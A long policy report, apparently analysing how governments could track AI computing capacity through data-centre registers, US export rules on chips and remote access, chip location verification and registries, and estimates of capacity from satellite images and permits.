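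On 27 November the EIA proposed a survey, Form EIA-872, of every data centre designed for at least 1 MW of IT power. The survey would also cover campuses whose buildings share power and cooling. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that the agency expects 1,400 respondents a year but has not listed the questions or said whether answering will be mandatory. The EIA would publish only totals, and the confidentiality law it cites allows individual answers to be used only for statistics, so an AI regulator could not obtain the form for a single site.

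Utilities may become a second source of data on computing sites. 商傳媒 reports that on 1 December Congress passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which directs the EIA to add these sites to Form 861, an existing form that utilities fill in. The EIA could then compare the utilities' figures with those from data-centre operators.

The European Union already has a compulsory scheme. Under the European Commission's 2024 regulation, operators must report if a site's installed IT power demand is at least 500 kW. The definition quoted by DLA Piper (2024) adds up the power demand of the network equipment, servers and storage in the computer room. If the figure changes during the year, operators report a weighted average. This obscures sudden increases, which an AI regulator would most like to see. A hall that received 20 MW of new chips in October would show an increase of only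 about 5 MW for the year.

Reports are due each May for the previous calendar year. About 770 sites have to file, according to IO+'s *EU's new data center rating has a green certificate loophole* (2026). The EU database shows only aggregates, although operators must publish some information about each site themselves. In September 2026 the Commission proposed to give every site a label graded from A to G. National Law Review's *European Commission Advances Data Center Sustainability Ratings* (2026) reports that the label would show power usage effectiveness. Anyone who knew a site's total energy use could divide it by that ratio to get the energy that reaches the computers. The scheme would not show which chips the computers use or who rents them.

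An American bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026* (S. 4727 in the Senate and H.R. 9183 in the House), would go further. It covers AI data centres with a maximum power capacity or peak load above 50 MW, and counts facilities together if they are on "contiguous, adjacent, or otherwise connected sites". Operators would report yearly to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) on energy, water, pollution, noise and electronic waste.

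The bill's reporting fields include electricity capacity and "performance per watt", but not chips or tenants. If the EPA defined performance as peak operations per second, multiplying the two figures would give a site's computing capacity. For the single campus, using GB200s at 8 bits, that is 2.4 × 10¹² operations per second per watt times 10⁹ watts, or 2.4 × 10²¹ operations per second. This would not work if the agency chose another measure, such as answers per watt. Only Democrats have sponsored the bill. LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026* (2026) shows that the House version went to committee in June. Both versions will lapse if they do not pass before this Congress ends in early January.

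| Scheme | Contents | What becomes public | Penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US cluster rule | Existence of clusters, then answers to BIS's questions | Nothing | None in the draft text | Proposed in 2024, never finalised |
| EIA survey | Energy use and site characteristics | National totals | None stated | Open for comment until 26 January 2027 |
| EU reporting | IT power, energy, water and heat | Some data from each site, and totals | Set by member states | In force since 2024, with labels due in 2027 |
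| US environmental bill | Energy, efficiency, water, pollution and waste | Everything except trade secrets | A fine after six months without a report | In committee |
| Malaysia's plan | Operators, locations, restricted GPUs and electricity use | Not announced | Not announced | Bill expected in 2027 |

### The triggers in one unit

The schemes set their reporting thresholds in IT power, total facility power or operations per second. The next table converts each threshold using GB200 chips at 8-bit precision. For the bill, the conversion assumes that 50 MW means total facility power and divides it by a peak PUE of 1.4 to get IT power. Malaysia has not announced a minimum size.

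| Scheme | Official trigger | IT power | GB200 chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU reporting | 500 kW of IT power | 0.5 MW | 240 | 600 |
| EIA survey | 1 MW of IT power | 1 MW | 480 | 1,200 |
| US environmental bill | Over 50 MW | 36 MW | 17,000 | 43,000 |
| US cluster rule | Over 10²⁰ operations per second | 42 MW | 20,000 | 51,000 |

The two energy statistics schemes cover sites as small as a few racks, while the other two cover only sites that would have ranked among the largest AI clusters of 2024. Many ordinary cloud sites fall between these thresholds. The 403 sites in the Harvard-led study had a median capacity of 36 MW and a mean of 39.9 MW, according to Tom's Hardware's *403 hyperscale US data centers used staggering 82 Terawatts of electricity*. The typical site is below both the 42 MW and the 50 MW thresholds, whether those figures are for IT power or facility power.

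One scattered site, with 25 MW of IT power and 35 MW of facility power, is also below both thresholds. If its owner replaced the GB200s with Rubin chips, the site would reach 1.75 × 10²⁰ operations per second, well above the cluster rule's threshold. It would draw no more power and would still be exempt from the environmental bill.

### The three test cases

For the American schemes, the table assumes that the campus and the scattered sites are in the United States. For the other schemes, it assumes that all three cases are in the EU or Malaysia.

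| Scheme | Single campus | Scattered sites | Foreign rental |
|---|---|---|---|
| US cluster rule | Covered, at 24 times the line | Covered only if the links make them one cluster | Not covered, at a quarter of the line |
| EIA survey | Covered | Covered as forty separate sites | Outside the United States |
| EU reporting | Covered | Covered as forty separate sites | Covered, but without the tenant |
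| US environmental bill | Covered | Covered only if fibre makes them "connected" | Outside the United States |
| Malaysia's plan | Covered, with its chips | Covered, with chips but perhaps not the tenant | Covered, with chips but perhaps not the tenant |

Every scheme covers the campus, but this adds little because a government would have known about it anyway. The scattered sites are a harder case. To train one model, they need links of just over a petabit per second, more than 3,000 times the speed in the cluster rule. But the rule refers to "data center networking", which a lawyer could argue means the cables inside a building. The developer could also argue that it never came into possession of a cluster because it rents the sites, while each landlord has capacity for only 6 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. BIS would still have heard about a large model trained at the sites, because the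 rule separately covered training runs above 10²⁶ operations.

The words "otherwise connected" in the environmental bill raise the same problem. If a fibre link counts as a connection, the forty sites form a 1.4 GW data centre, but if only a shared fence or power supply counts, none of them has to report. The bill also puts the duty on the operator, without making clear which of the forty landlords would file for the group. Congress could settle both questions by adding a sentence that requires all the sites one customer uses to be counted together.

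Only Malaysia's plan might reveal the chips in the foreign rental, and only if they are in Malaysia. It would show about 4,800 restricted GPUs at a 10 MW site. A Chinese company renting them through a local cloud firm might not count as an operator or a hyperscale customer, so its name might not appear.

### The smallest useful register

A register for AI governance needs only five kinds of information.

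| Field | What the operator files | What a regulator can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Address, operator, and owners of the building and the chips | Know whom to question or order to stop |
| Tenant | Each large customer's name, parent company and home country | Add up one company's computing across sites |
| Chips | The number of each model | Calculate operations per second |
| Power | IT and facility capacity, from the grid and on site | Check whether the chip count is plausible |
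| Network links | Other computing sites it connects to, and how fast | Judge which sites could train one model together |

A sensible threshold would be 10¹⁹ dense 8-bit operations per second, or about 5,000 H100e. That is 2,000 GB200s, using a little over 4 MW of IT power. The threshold has to be this low to include the foreign rental, which has 12,000 H100e, with some margin. Universities and most ordinary businesses would stay below it.

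Tenants should also file a report when the total computing they rent, wherever it is located, exceeds the reporting threshold. A company renting at forty scattered sites would then have to list them all, and each landlord would name the company in its own filing. If the company left out ten sites, the landlords' filings would reveal the omission. Because a company could hide its total by renting through subsidiaries, the register needs the name of each tenant's parent company. Cloud firms that already check customers under export law could supply it.

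The register has to be more current than an energy report. If a tenant moved into a European site in January 2027, the report for that year would not be due until May 2028. The cluster rule was more timely, with quarterly notices covering the next six months. Operators could confirm the whole entry each quarter and report a new large tenant or a big delivery of chips within two weeks. Even that would be too slow to catch a particular training run, since the single campus performs 10²⁶ operations in 39 hours, but a regulator could use the register to see who was able to carry out such a run.

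### What a register would cost and risk

Companies have good reasons to keep these details private. A rival that knew which chips were at a single campus could work out roughly how large a model its owner might train in 90 days. In Texas, 95% of the projects in the governor's audit had answered its more than 250 questions by early December, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). But when ERCOT asked more than 400 projects for permission to publish their answers, only six were open to it. An official thought they might be worried about revealing exact locations, and ERCOT now plans to publish only the county.

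Companies will tell a government a lot if it keeps their answers private. A confidential register, with totals published by region and chip type, would probably provide most of the benefit. However, journalists and researchers could not check individual entries, so the government would need its own inspectors. The environmental bill takes the opposite approach, and its exemption for trade secrets might well remove the details that matter most for AI.

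Physical security is a stronger reason than trade secrecy to keep a register confidential. A complete list of sites, tenants and fibre links would help a saboteur or a foreign intelligence service. Hiding the location of a gigawatt campus achieves little, because Epoch AI already lists the largest ones. Small sites and network routes are harder to find, and a register would put their details in one place, where a hacker could steal them. The agency could store records of tenants and links separately from addresses, though this would make the register less convenient to use.

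The cost of reporting is small by comparison. The EIA estimates that its form would take 12,200 hours a year in total and cost $1.16 million, or about $830 per respondent. The form covers sites above 1 MW, so if the EIA's count is right, an American register of sites above 4 MW would start with fewer than 1,400 entries. Even if each entry took ten times as long as the EIA's form, companies would pay under $12 million a year in total, about 0.03% of the cost of building one gigawatt site. Inspections would add to the cost, but a regulator could limit this by visiting only a sample of sites.

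A lawsuit could do more damage to a register than its cost. In 2024 the EIA used emergency powers to survey cryptocurrency miners, but stopped after two companies sued, calling the survey rushed and invasive, as Kearney reported for Reuters. The agency has since started with voluntary pilots, followed by a comment period. A register of chips and customers is more intrusive than an energy survey, and would be safest from legal challenge if Congress passed a law specifically for it.

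The most serious risk is that officials come to treat the register as complete, even though smugglers and secret projects would not report to it. A regulator can check how complete it is by comparing it with chip sales. If 33 million H100e are running worldwide and 72% of them are in the United States, an American register should add up to about 24 million. A total of 20 million would leave 4 million missing, enough for three sites like the single campus. The sales estimate is too rough for such a gap to prove that anyone is hiding chips, but exact shipment figures from chip designers would make the comparison much more precise. Publishing the gap along with the total would also discourage overconfidence in the register.

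### Registers at tens of gigawatts

Ten gigawatts of IT power could take up ten entries in a register or four hundred, depending on whether companies build gigawatt campuses or rent 25 MW sites. Campuses are easy to register because they take a year or more to build, their owners rarely change, and a regulator could inspect every one. Their users are harder to track because they can change within months. Anthropic's contract with SpaceXAI, for example, lets the customer leave on 90 days' notice. Small sites are harder still, because tenants can move into existing buildings. Most of the work of keeping a register up to date would therefore go into small sites, which hold a minority of the computing.

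New chips also change which sites the triggers cover. A site just under the environmental bill's 50 MW threshold holds about 43,000 H100e of GB200s but would hold about 126,000 H100e of Rubin chips, so a threshold in megawatts exempts more computing with each generation. If the threshold is in operations per second, newer chips bring smaller sites under the rule. A site with GB200s reaches the cluster rule's 10²⁰ at 42 MW, while one with Rubin chips would reach it at 14 MW and would reach the 10¹⁹ trigger suggested here at 1.4 MW.

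It would be better to leave the trigger unchanged for several years, even though the number of filings would grow. Regulators could keep that number steady by raising the trigger each year, but if they matched the recent growth in chip sales, about 2.5-fold a year, the trigger would reach 12,500 H100e after one year and the foreign rental would no longer have to be reported. Filings take little work, and the small foreign site is among the hardest cases to detect by other means.

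## Tracking chips after they are sold

A register of data centres shows which chips a site holds when its operator files, but the chips can later leave and new customers can start using them. Governments have four possible tools for following chips after a sale:

- An export licence is permission to send certain chips to a named recipient.
- A customer check finds out who rents computing from a data centre and who owns that customer.
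- Location verification tests whether a chip is in the country or site where its owner says it is.
- A chip registry records who owns each individual chip, from the factory to disposal.

The United States already uses licences and customer checks, but no government keeps a full registry of individual chips. NVIDIA has started to require location verification at some foreign data centres. Most of the law is American because American companies design most AI chips, and US export rules still apply to a chip after it leaves the country.

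### Export licences

To export a restricted chip, a company tells BIS what it will ship, who will receive it and how they will use it. BIS's decision depends mainly on the destination. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), BIS presumes it will refuse most sales to China, decides case by case on some weaker chips, and presumes it will approve sales to the United Arab Emirates and several other countries. Since November 2023, sellers have also needed a licence to supply the foreign sites of companies headquartered in China, as BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms.

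A licence file describes a planned delivery, including the recipient and the quantity. It doesn't change if the recipient later sells the chips or rents them out. Ordinary purchases in most of Europe need no licence, so BIS has no such file for those chips.

### Why renting was outside export law

Export law developed to control goods, software and technical knowledge that cross a border. A company that rents computing receives none of these. It sends data and gets results back, while the chips stay in the provider's building. BIS therefore concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that export rules did not cover the service, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

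Tracking chips after they were sold mattered little until the United States stopped selling its best chips to China. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became top-ten importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), and data centres there rented computing to Chinese companies that could not buy the chips themselves.

BIS now argues that some of this was already illegal. Its 2023 rule restricted chips "for an entity" headquartered in China, which BIS interprets as covering any data centre where a Chinese company uses more than half of the computing. It advises companies that broke the rule under this interpretation to report themselves.

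That position is hard to reconcile with BIS's earlier behaviour. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it explicit power over rented computing, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. The House passed the bill, but it never became law. A data-centre owner who challenged BIS in court would therefore have a serious argument. NVIDIA says it supports legislation to settle the question.

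### The 12 million line

BIS published a rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", on 19 November 2026, and it took effect the same day. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States if the sender has "knowledge" that the site provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

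Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, and 758 H100s together exceed the threshold. With newer chips, it takes fewer to exceed it.

| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12 million | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 758 | 1.1 MW |
| GB200 | 40,000 | 301 | 0.63 MW |
| Rubin | 140,000 | 86 | 0.22 MW |

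For the GB200, that means five racks. National Law Review also arrives at five, although it uses a slightly slower version of the chip.

At 8 bits, the threshold of 12 million TPP equals 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. The cluster rule that BIS drafted in 2024 started at 10²⁰, about 67 times as much. A tenant using exactly 12 million TPP at 30% utilisation could perform 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, and would need eight and a half months to reach the EU's training threshold of 10²⁵. The TPP threshold is low enough to cover nearly any Chinese company that wants to train a large model abroad on a single provider's chips, though inference for a modest number of users would fall below it.

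### How BIS adds up linked sites

An operator can't avoid the rule by dividing a customer's chips among several buildings. BIS counts "linked data centers" together if their networks let them "share resources, balance workloads, and replicate data as a unified whole". The links can be digital or physical, so sites can count as linked without a dedicated cable between them.

This is clearer than the phrase "data center networking" in the 2024 draft, but it still depends on how the sites work together rather than on who rents them. Suppose a Chinese company rents 300 GB200s from each of sixteen unrelated cloud firms. Each firm is exactly at the limit and needs no licence, but the customer has 4,800 chips, as many as in the foreign rental. If the customer used them all to train one model, BIS could argue that it had linked the sites. That argument would be weaker if each site ran separate jobs.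 None of the cloud firms would know about the other fifteen. A register where tenants reported their total computing would close this gap.

### The duty to examine customers

A chip seller can't avoid the rule by not asking questions. "Knowledge" in export law includes awareness that something is highly probable, and BIS expects the seller to obtain evidence of how the data centre checks its own customers. Those checks have to look for direct or indirect ownership or control by anyone in the restricted countries. If the data centre won't or can't provide enough information, BIS presumes the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

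The checks also have to go beyond the customer who signs the contract. A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as Chinese because of its parent. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule also covers an independent Singapore company if it trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one. Control is harder to judge than ownership, but Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reads the rule as requiring companies to consider both, so checking the share register may not be enough.

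A data centre that starts to serve Chinese companies above the threshold must get a licence even if its chips arrived years ago, because BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer. Sellers who ship chips without a licence must warn their customers about this rule. Sites that already served such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

An exception covers systems that only rank or suggest products and content. A Chinese retailer could use it to recommend shoes online, but not to run a chatbot that describes them. The supplier must give BIS the customer's name and the amount of computing.

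Private companies keep most of the evidence from customer checks. BIS can demand it from a seller, but the rule doesn't create a central list of who rents what. An official who wanted one company's total would have to ask every seller and data centre that might have dealt with that company.

### Five countries and monthly reports

The same rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, no matter who will use them. BIS considers the risk of diversion to China unusually high in these countries and can add other countries to the list. When it reviews licence applications, it looks at how well the country enforces its own export controls and cooperates with American officials.

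Recipients headquartered in the United States, or with an American ultimate parent, need no licence. Their suppliers must instead report each month's deliveries to BIS by the first business day of the next month. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists what the reports contain: everyone involved and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. These reports could give the US government a current count of the chips that American cloud companies install in the five countries. But the list doesn't include serial numbers, so an inspector who found a chip elsewhere couldn't use the reports to trace it to a particular delivery.

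### The repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule

The November rule formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025. The Diffusion Rule would have required a licence to export advanced chips to almost every country, with exceptions for close allies, and capped how much computing many other countries could import. It would also have restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

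The old rule would have exempted small orders, up to 26.9 million TPP per recipient each year, or about 1,700 H100s (Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025)). The new line is less than half of that, but it limits how much computing Chinese companies and others from restricted countries can use at once, rather than how much one recipient can import in a year.

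The main loss for tracking is coverage. Under the Diffusion Rule, BIS could have built a record of large shipments to many more countries. It now has good records for China, the five countries and a few other destinations, and relies on private customer checks elsewhere. The benefit of the change is that many harmless buyers avoid paperwork that BIS has few staff to read.

### What is known about smuggling

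Licences and customer checks depend on people telling the truth. Smugglers usually buy chips legally through a shell company or distributor in a third country, relabel them and send them to China, as Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy explains in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The shell company then disappears. Grunewald says shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000 at a time.

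Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e would be 36% of the computing held by Chinese companies at the end of 2025, and more than half the computing of the single campus. The *Financial Times* found that $1 billion of NVIDIA chips reached China secretly in three months. That would buy about 33,000 H100s at $30,000 each. At that rate, smuggling 660,000 would take five years. If Epoch AI's figure is right, the newspaper probably found only part of the trade, or many of the chips were newer models that each count as more than one H100e.

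In November 2025 the US Justice Department indicted three Chinese nationals on charges of sending advanced chips to China through Thailand and Malaysia. The following March it charged three people with conspiring to smuggle chips worth billions of dollars (Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*). These charges are not proof, but they fit the Malaysian trade minister's account of re-exported GPUs.

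NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion. By October 2026 the company described the diversion that authorities and journalists had found as insignificant compared with the computing China already has. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate, though the estimate, unlike NVIDIA's statement, also covers chips that nobody has found.

### Measuring distance by signal delay

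Location verification could expose smuggled chips without relying on the buyer's word. One method measures how long a chip takes to reply to a message:

1. A trusted "landmark" server at a known address sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back.
3. The server stops the clock and checks that the signature belongs to that chip.
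4. The server multiplies the delay by the signal's speed and halves the result, because the message travelled both ways.

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second. Suppose a chip should be in Johor Bahru, in southern Malaysia, and a landmark in Singapore receives its reply after 4 milliseconds:

Maximum distance = 200,000 km/s × 0.004 s ÷ 2 = 400 km

The chip must be within 400 km of Singapore. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km away, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. Even if the signal travelled at the speed of light, 300,000 km per second, the limit would rise only to 600 km. Hainan, China's southernmost province, is almost 2,000 km from Singapore.

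The method can prove that a chip is near the server but not that it is far away, because a reply can be delayed for many reasons but can't travel faster than light. A reply after 30 milliseconds would put the chip within 3,000 km of the server, a range that includes both Johor Bahru and Shenzhen. A slow reply might be caused by smuggling or a congested network, so the server has to repeat the test and use the fastest reply.

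A 400 km circle also covers Singapore and part of Indonesia. That is precise enough to rule out China but not to identify a building. The test has to be stricter near China's borders. Hanoi is little more than 100 km from China, so a chip would have to reply to a landmark there within about a millisecond.

Someone who extracted a chip's secret key could put it in a device near the landmark and reply from there, but doing this for thousands of chips would be hard if each had its own key. Disconnecting a chip from the internet is much easier. A missing reply doesn't prove smuggling, since the chip may have failed or be on a sealed network, but it helps inspectors decide where to go first.

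The technology for tracking chips partly exists. Modern GPUs can already prove their identity, and developers have demonstrated the method on H100s. On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA said it would require some foreign cloud companies that specialise in AI to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for checking which chips they have and where, so that BIS can audit the results (CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*). The software covers more than 100,000 GPUs, about 1.5% of the 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips that NVIDIA had shipped outside China by October 2025. NVIDIA will also visit sites after delivery, but it has not disclosed any penalties for customers who don't comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

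### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would replace NVIDIA's voluntary programme with a legal duty. It directs the Commerce Department, which includes BIS, to require a way of tracking the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad. Companies would also have to report credible signs of diversion. The bill would allow site inspections or sworn statements instead of signals from the chip. Signals are the hardest of the three to evade, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research group, found in September that they would also be the cheapest, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

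Supporters argue that current law makes smuggling too easy to hide. BIS can't inspect every foreign site, and by the time it learns of a missing shipment, the company that bought it may no longer exist. A regular test would let BIS learn of missing chips within days instead of months.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could comply. They never put this in writing, and NVIDIA has not confirmed it. The company's decision to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some customers supports Foster's account, but it doesn't show that the method would work against a customer who tries to cheat.

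Pressure on NVIDIA increased in November after reports about Huang's relationship with an executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore customer that US authorities are investigating over alleged smuggling to China. Megaspeed says it complies with export law. The Senate had already included the Chip Security Act and two related measures in its version of the annual defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access, and the Match Act would press American allies to stop selling China chipmaking equipment.

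Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker who needed to approve the three measures did so on 3 December. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill that contains them, but they will probably become law because it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

The Chip Security Act would track chips but would not let anyone switch off a smuggled one. Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year, under which an advanced chip would need a licence to operate and would have to verify it before going online. The system would then control chips as well as track them, but a hacker or a faulty licence server might stop lawful data centres.

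### A registry of individual chips

In 2024, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* proposed an international chip registry. The manufacturer would give each chip a hard-to-forge identity and record its first owner in the registry. Each later owner would report a sale, a move to another site or the chip's destruction, and the registry would keep the whole history. Inspectors could then look up any chip they found and see who was last responsible for it.

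The United States has tried only a limited version, at foreign data centres that joined an approval programme. The programme, which the November rule abolished, required them to send BIS an inventory of their restricted chips twice a year, with the date each delivery arrived (Export Compliance Daily (2024)).

Inspectors could check a chip registry by sampling it at random. If a tenth of the chips registered at a site are missing and inspectors choose 45 entries, the probability that all 45 chips are present is 0.9⁴⁵, or less than 1%. If only one chip in a hundred is missing, they need about 300 entries for a 95% chance of finding a missing chip. The sample size needed is almost the same whether the registry has 10,000 entries or 10 million. But the inspectors must choose the chips themselves and read identities from the hardware rather than from labels.

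Disposal is a weak point because chips fail all the time in large data centres, and an owner could report a working chip as scrap and sell it. The registry would need proof of destruction, or at least a comparison of each owner's reported failure rate with the normal one. Even an accurate registry would record owners rather than users, so it could not replace checks on who rents the chips.

### The three test cases

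| Tool | Single campus | Scattered sites | Foreign rental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export licences | None needed inside the United States | None needed inside the United States | Needed, because of the Chinese tenant |
| Customer checks | None under the November rule | None in the United States, but sellers must ask about tenants abroad | Needed, at 16 times the line |
| Location verification under the Chip Security Act | Exported chips only | Exported chips only | Chips pass, because they are where they should be |
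| Full chip registry | Every chip and its owner | Every chip and its owner, but perhaps not the tenant | Every chip and its owner, but not the tenant |

The single campus has 19 billion aggregate TPP, about 1,600 times the threshold, but is subject to almost no chip-tracking requirements. That makes sense because the rules are meant to keep chips from China, but it means the US government learns very little from them about the largest sites. The rule doesn't apply if a Chinese company rents computing inside the United States, because nobody has exported the chips. National Law Review notes that the rule's text refers throughout to foreign data centres.

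The scattered sites, each with about 480 million TPP, would leave better records abroad than in the United States. If all forty were in Malaysia and an American company received the chips, its suppliers would have to report every delivery to BIS. If Malaysian landlords received them, each shipment would need a licence. The same sites in Ohio would generate neither delivery reports nor licence records.

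For the foreign rental, the new rule is the most useful tool so far. The site's 4,800 chips total 192 million TPP, and its owner must either get a licence or cut the Chinese tenant's share to 300 chips, about 6% of the site. Because the tenant uses all the computing, BIS could also argue that the seller needed a licence under the 2023 rule.

Enforcement is less certain because the chips are already in place, the owner is outside the United States, and BIS may not know about the tenant. An owner that breaks the rules risks being unable to buy more American chips, which matters a great deal to a growing cloud company but much less to one that has all the chips it wants. Host governments also have a reason to cooperate, since BIS has warned of import restrictions and tighter chip licensing for countries that tolerate evasion, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote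 Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

### Millions of chips a year

If the growth in chip sales continued through 2026, the year's output would equal about 13 million GB200s. A database could easily hold that many entries, since banks keep far larger ones. Manufacturers deliver many of these chips in complete racks, and 13 million chips would fill about 180,000 racks. Because ownership is concentrated, a registry of the chips held by a few large buyers could cover most of the world's AI computing.

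Checking customers takes more work than checking owners because customers change more often. The 12 million line limits how many customers matter. About 28% of AI computing, or roughly 9 million H100e, is outside the United States, so at most about 12,000 customers abroad could be above the line at once. The true number must be far smaller, because large companies use most of the capacity themselves. But data centre operators still have to learn something about their small customers to be sure that they aren't fronts for one large company.

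Resales are harder to track than first sales. The first buyer of a large shipment is usually well known, but a used server may pass through several dealers who don't know American export law. Older chips will become cheaper as data centres replace them, and a thousand second-hand H100s would be enough to exceed the threshold.

Chips already sold are a larger gap. The roughly 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 all predate NVIDIA's decision to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some customers. Owners could add location checks to many of these chips by installing software. Honest owners might do so in return for easier access to new chips, but smugglers won't. A registry that started in 2027 would therefore need an amnesty or an inventory of existing stock, and some chips would never appear in it.

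Chips from outside the American supply chain would also be missing. The November rule is meant to keep that group small by requiring foreign factories to get a licence before they ship advanced data-centre chips for a designer that BIS has neither approved nor authorised. This affects even some companies in friendly countries such as Israel, but it does little about chips that Huawei designs and Chinese factories make. A foreign data centre that loses its Chinese tenant because of the rule could buy Huawei's chips instead. Huawei's output in the last quarter of 2025 would have filled eleven sites the size of the foreign rental, though for now demand inside China leaves few of those chips for anyone else.

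## Estimating capacity from satellite images and permits

Registers and export licences depend on what companies file, but a satellite can photograph a data centre without its owner's permission. The equipment outside the building gives a rough idea of how much computing is inside. Epoch AI bases its figures for individual sites mostly on analysis of such images, combined with permits and company statements.

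### From a news story to a chip count

Epoch AI usually starts its search by checking company announcements, news, social media and other databases for mentions of new sites. It first learned of Amazon's data centres in Mississippi, for example, from the *New York Times*. Once the researchers knew that some were in Madison County, they looked through satellite images for freshly cleared land, found large buildings on it and recognised the design from an Amazon site in Indiana. A search for one site can also turn up others. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus in Ohio, the researchers came across Amazon and Microsoft data centres.

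A data centre can look like a large warehouse in satellite images, so researchers look outside the building for cooling units with fans, a row of backup generators and a substation. Diesel generators pollute, so American developers normally need an air-quality permit for them, and the application lists the number of generators and the power of each. Backup capacity often matches a site's peak demand, which gives a second estimate of its power, though the largest AI sites increasingly install less backup than that.

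The main estimate comes from cooling. Nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, and the equipment that removes it has to be big enough for the hottest days. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model predicts a unit's capacity from its type, its floor area and the number and diameter of its fans. Then:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

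The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting, and lies somewhere between 1 and the site's peak PUE.

Epoch AI estimates the chips last, because images don't show them. If nobody has disclosed the type, it assumes that the owner installed whatever chips it was buying about three months earlier. For instance, it would assume that a Microsoft building that opened by the second quarter of 2025 contains B200s.

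### Seven cooling towers in Omaha

At one of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, an image shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch AI's model gives them a combined capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit document states how much water the towers can handle, which allows a check:

- Water flow: 144,480 gallons per minute.
- At 3 gallons per minute per "cooling tower ton", the industry's unit: 48,160 tons.
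- At 4,396 watts per ton: 48,160 × 4,396 W ≈ 211.7 MW.

The two figures differ by less than 1%. This is good evidence that the model can estimate a cooling tower's capacity, but much weaker evidence that it can estimate the computers' power. At Google's default peak PUE of 1.2, 210.5 MW of cooling would correspond to at least 175 MW of IT power, yet Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists only 79 MW for each building. Spare towers might explain some of the gap. Epoch AI also warns that a unit's real capacity can be half or double the prediction, depending on how the operator runs it. Even when a permit matches the estimate almost exactly, analysts still have to judge how much of the cooling the computers need.

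The choice of chips matters even more. The site will have five buildings, if Google builds on all the land it has cleared.

| Building | Start of operation | IT power | Computing added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 H100e |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 H100e |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 79 MW | 111,000 H100e |
| 4 | January 2028 (projection) | 79 MW | 304,000 H100e |
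| 5 | July 2028 (projection) | 79 MW | 401,000 H100e |

All five have the same IT power, but Epoch AI expects the last to hold ten times as much computing as the first. The whole difference comes from assumptions about which of its own chips Google will install. Even with a clear satellite image, an observer who was wrong about the chips by one generation could easily misjudge computing capacity by a factor of two.

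### How accurate the estimates are

Stargate Abilene is better documented than most sites. Epoch AI had six sources for the facility power of each building, with values from 139 to 190 MW. Some were direct reports, and others were calculations from cooling equipment or chips. Epoch AI chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent figure. Using the highest value would have raised the estimate by 29%.

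Epoch AI's margin of error is a factor of 1.4 for about 80% of its IT power estimates, so a campus it estimates at 1 GW would probably have between about 710 MW and 1.4 GW. The latest version of its database has 99 sites, so roughly 20 of the estimates are probably off by more than a factor of 1.4.

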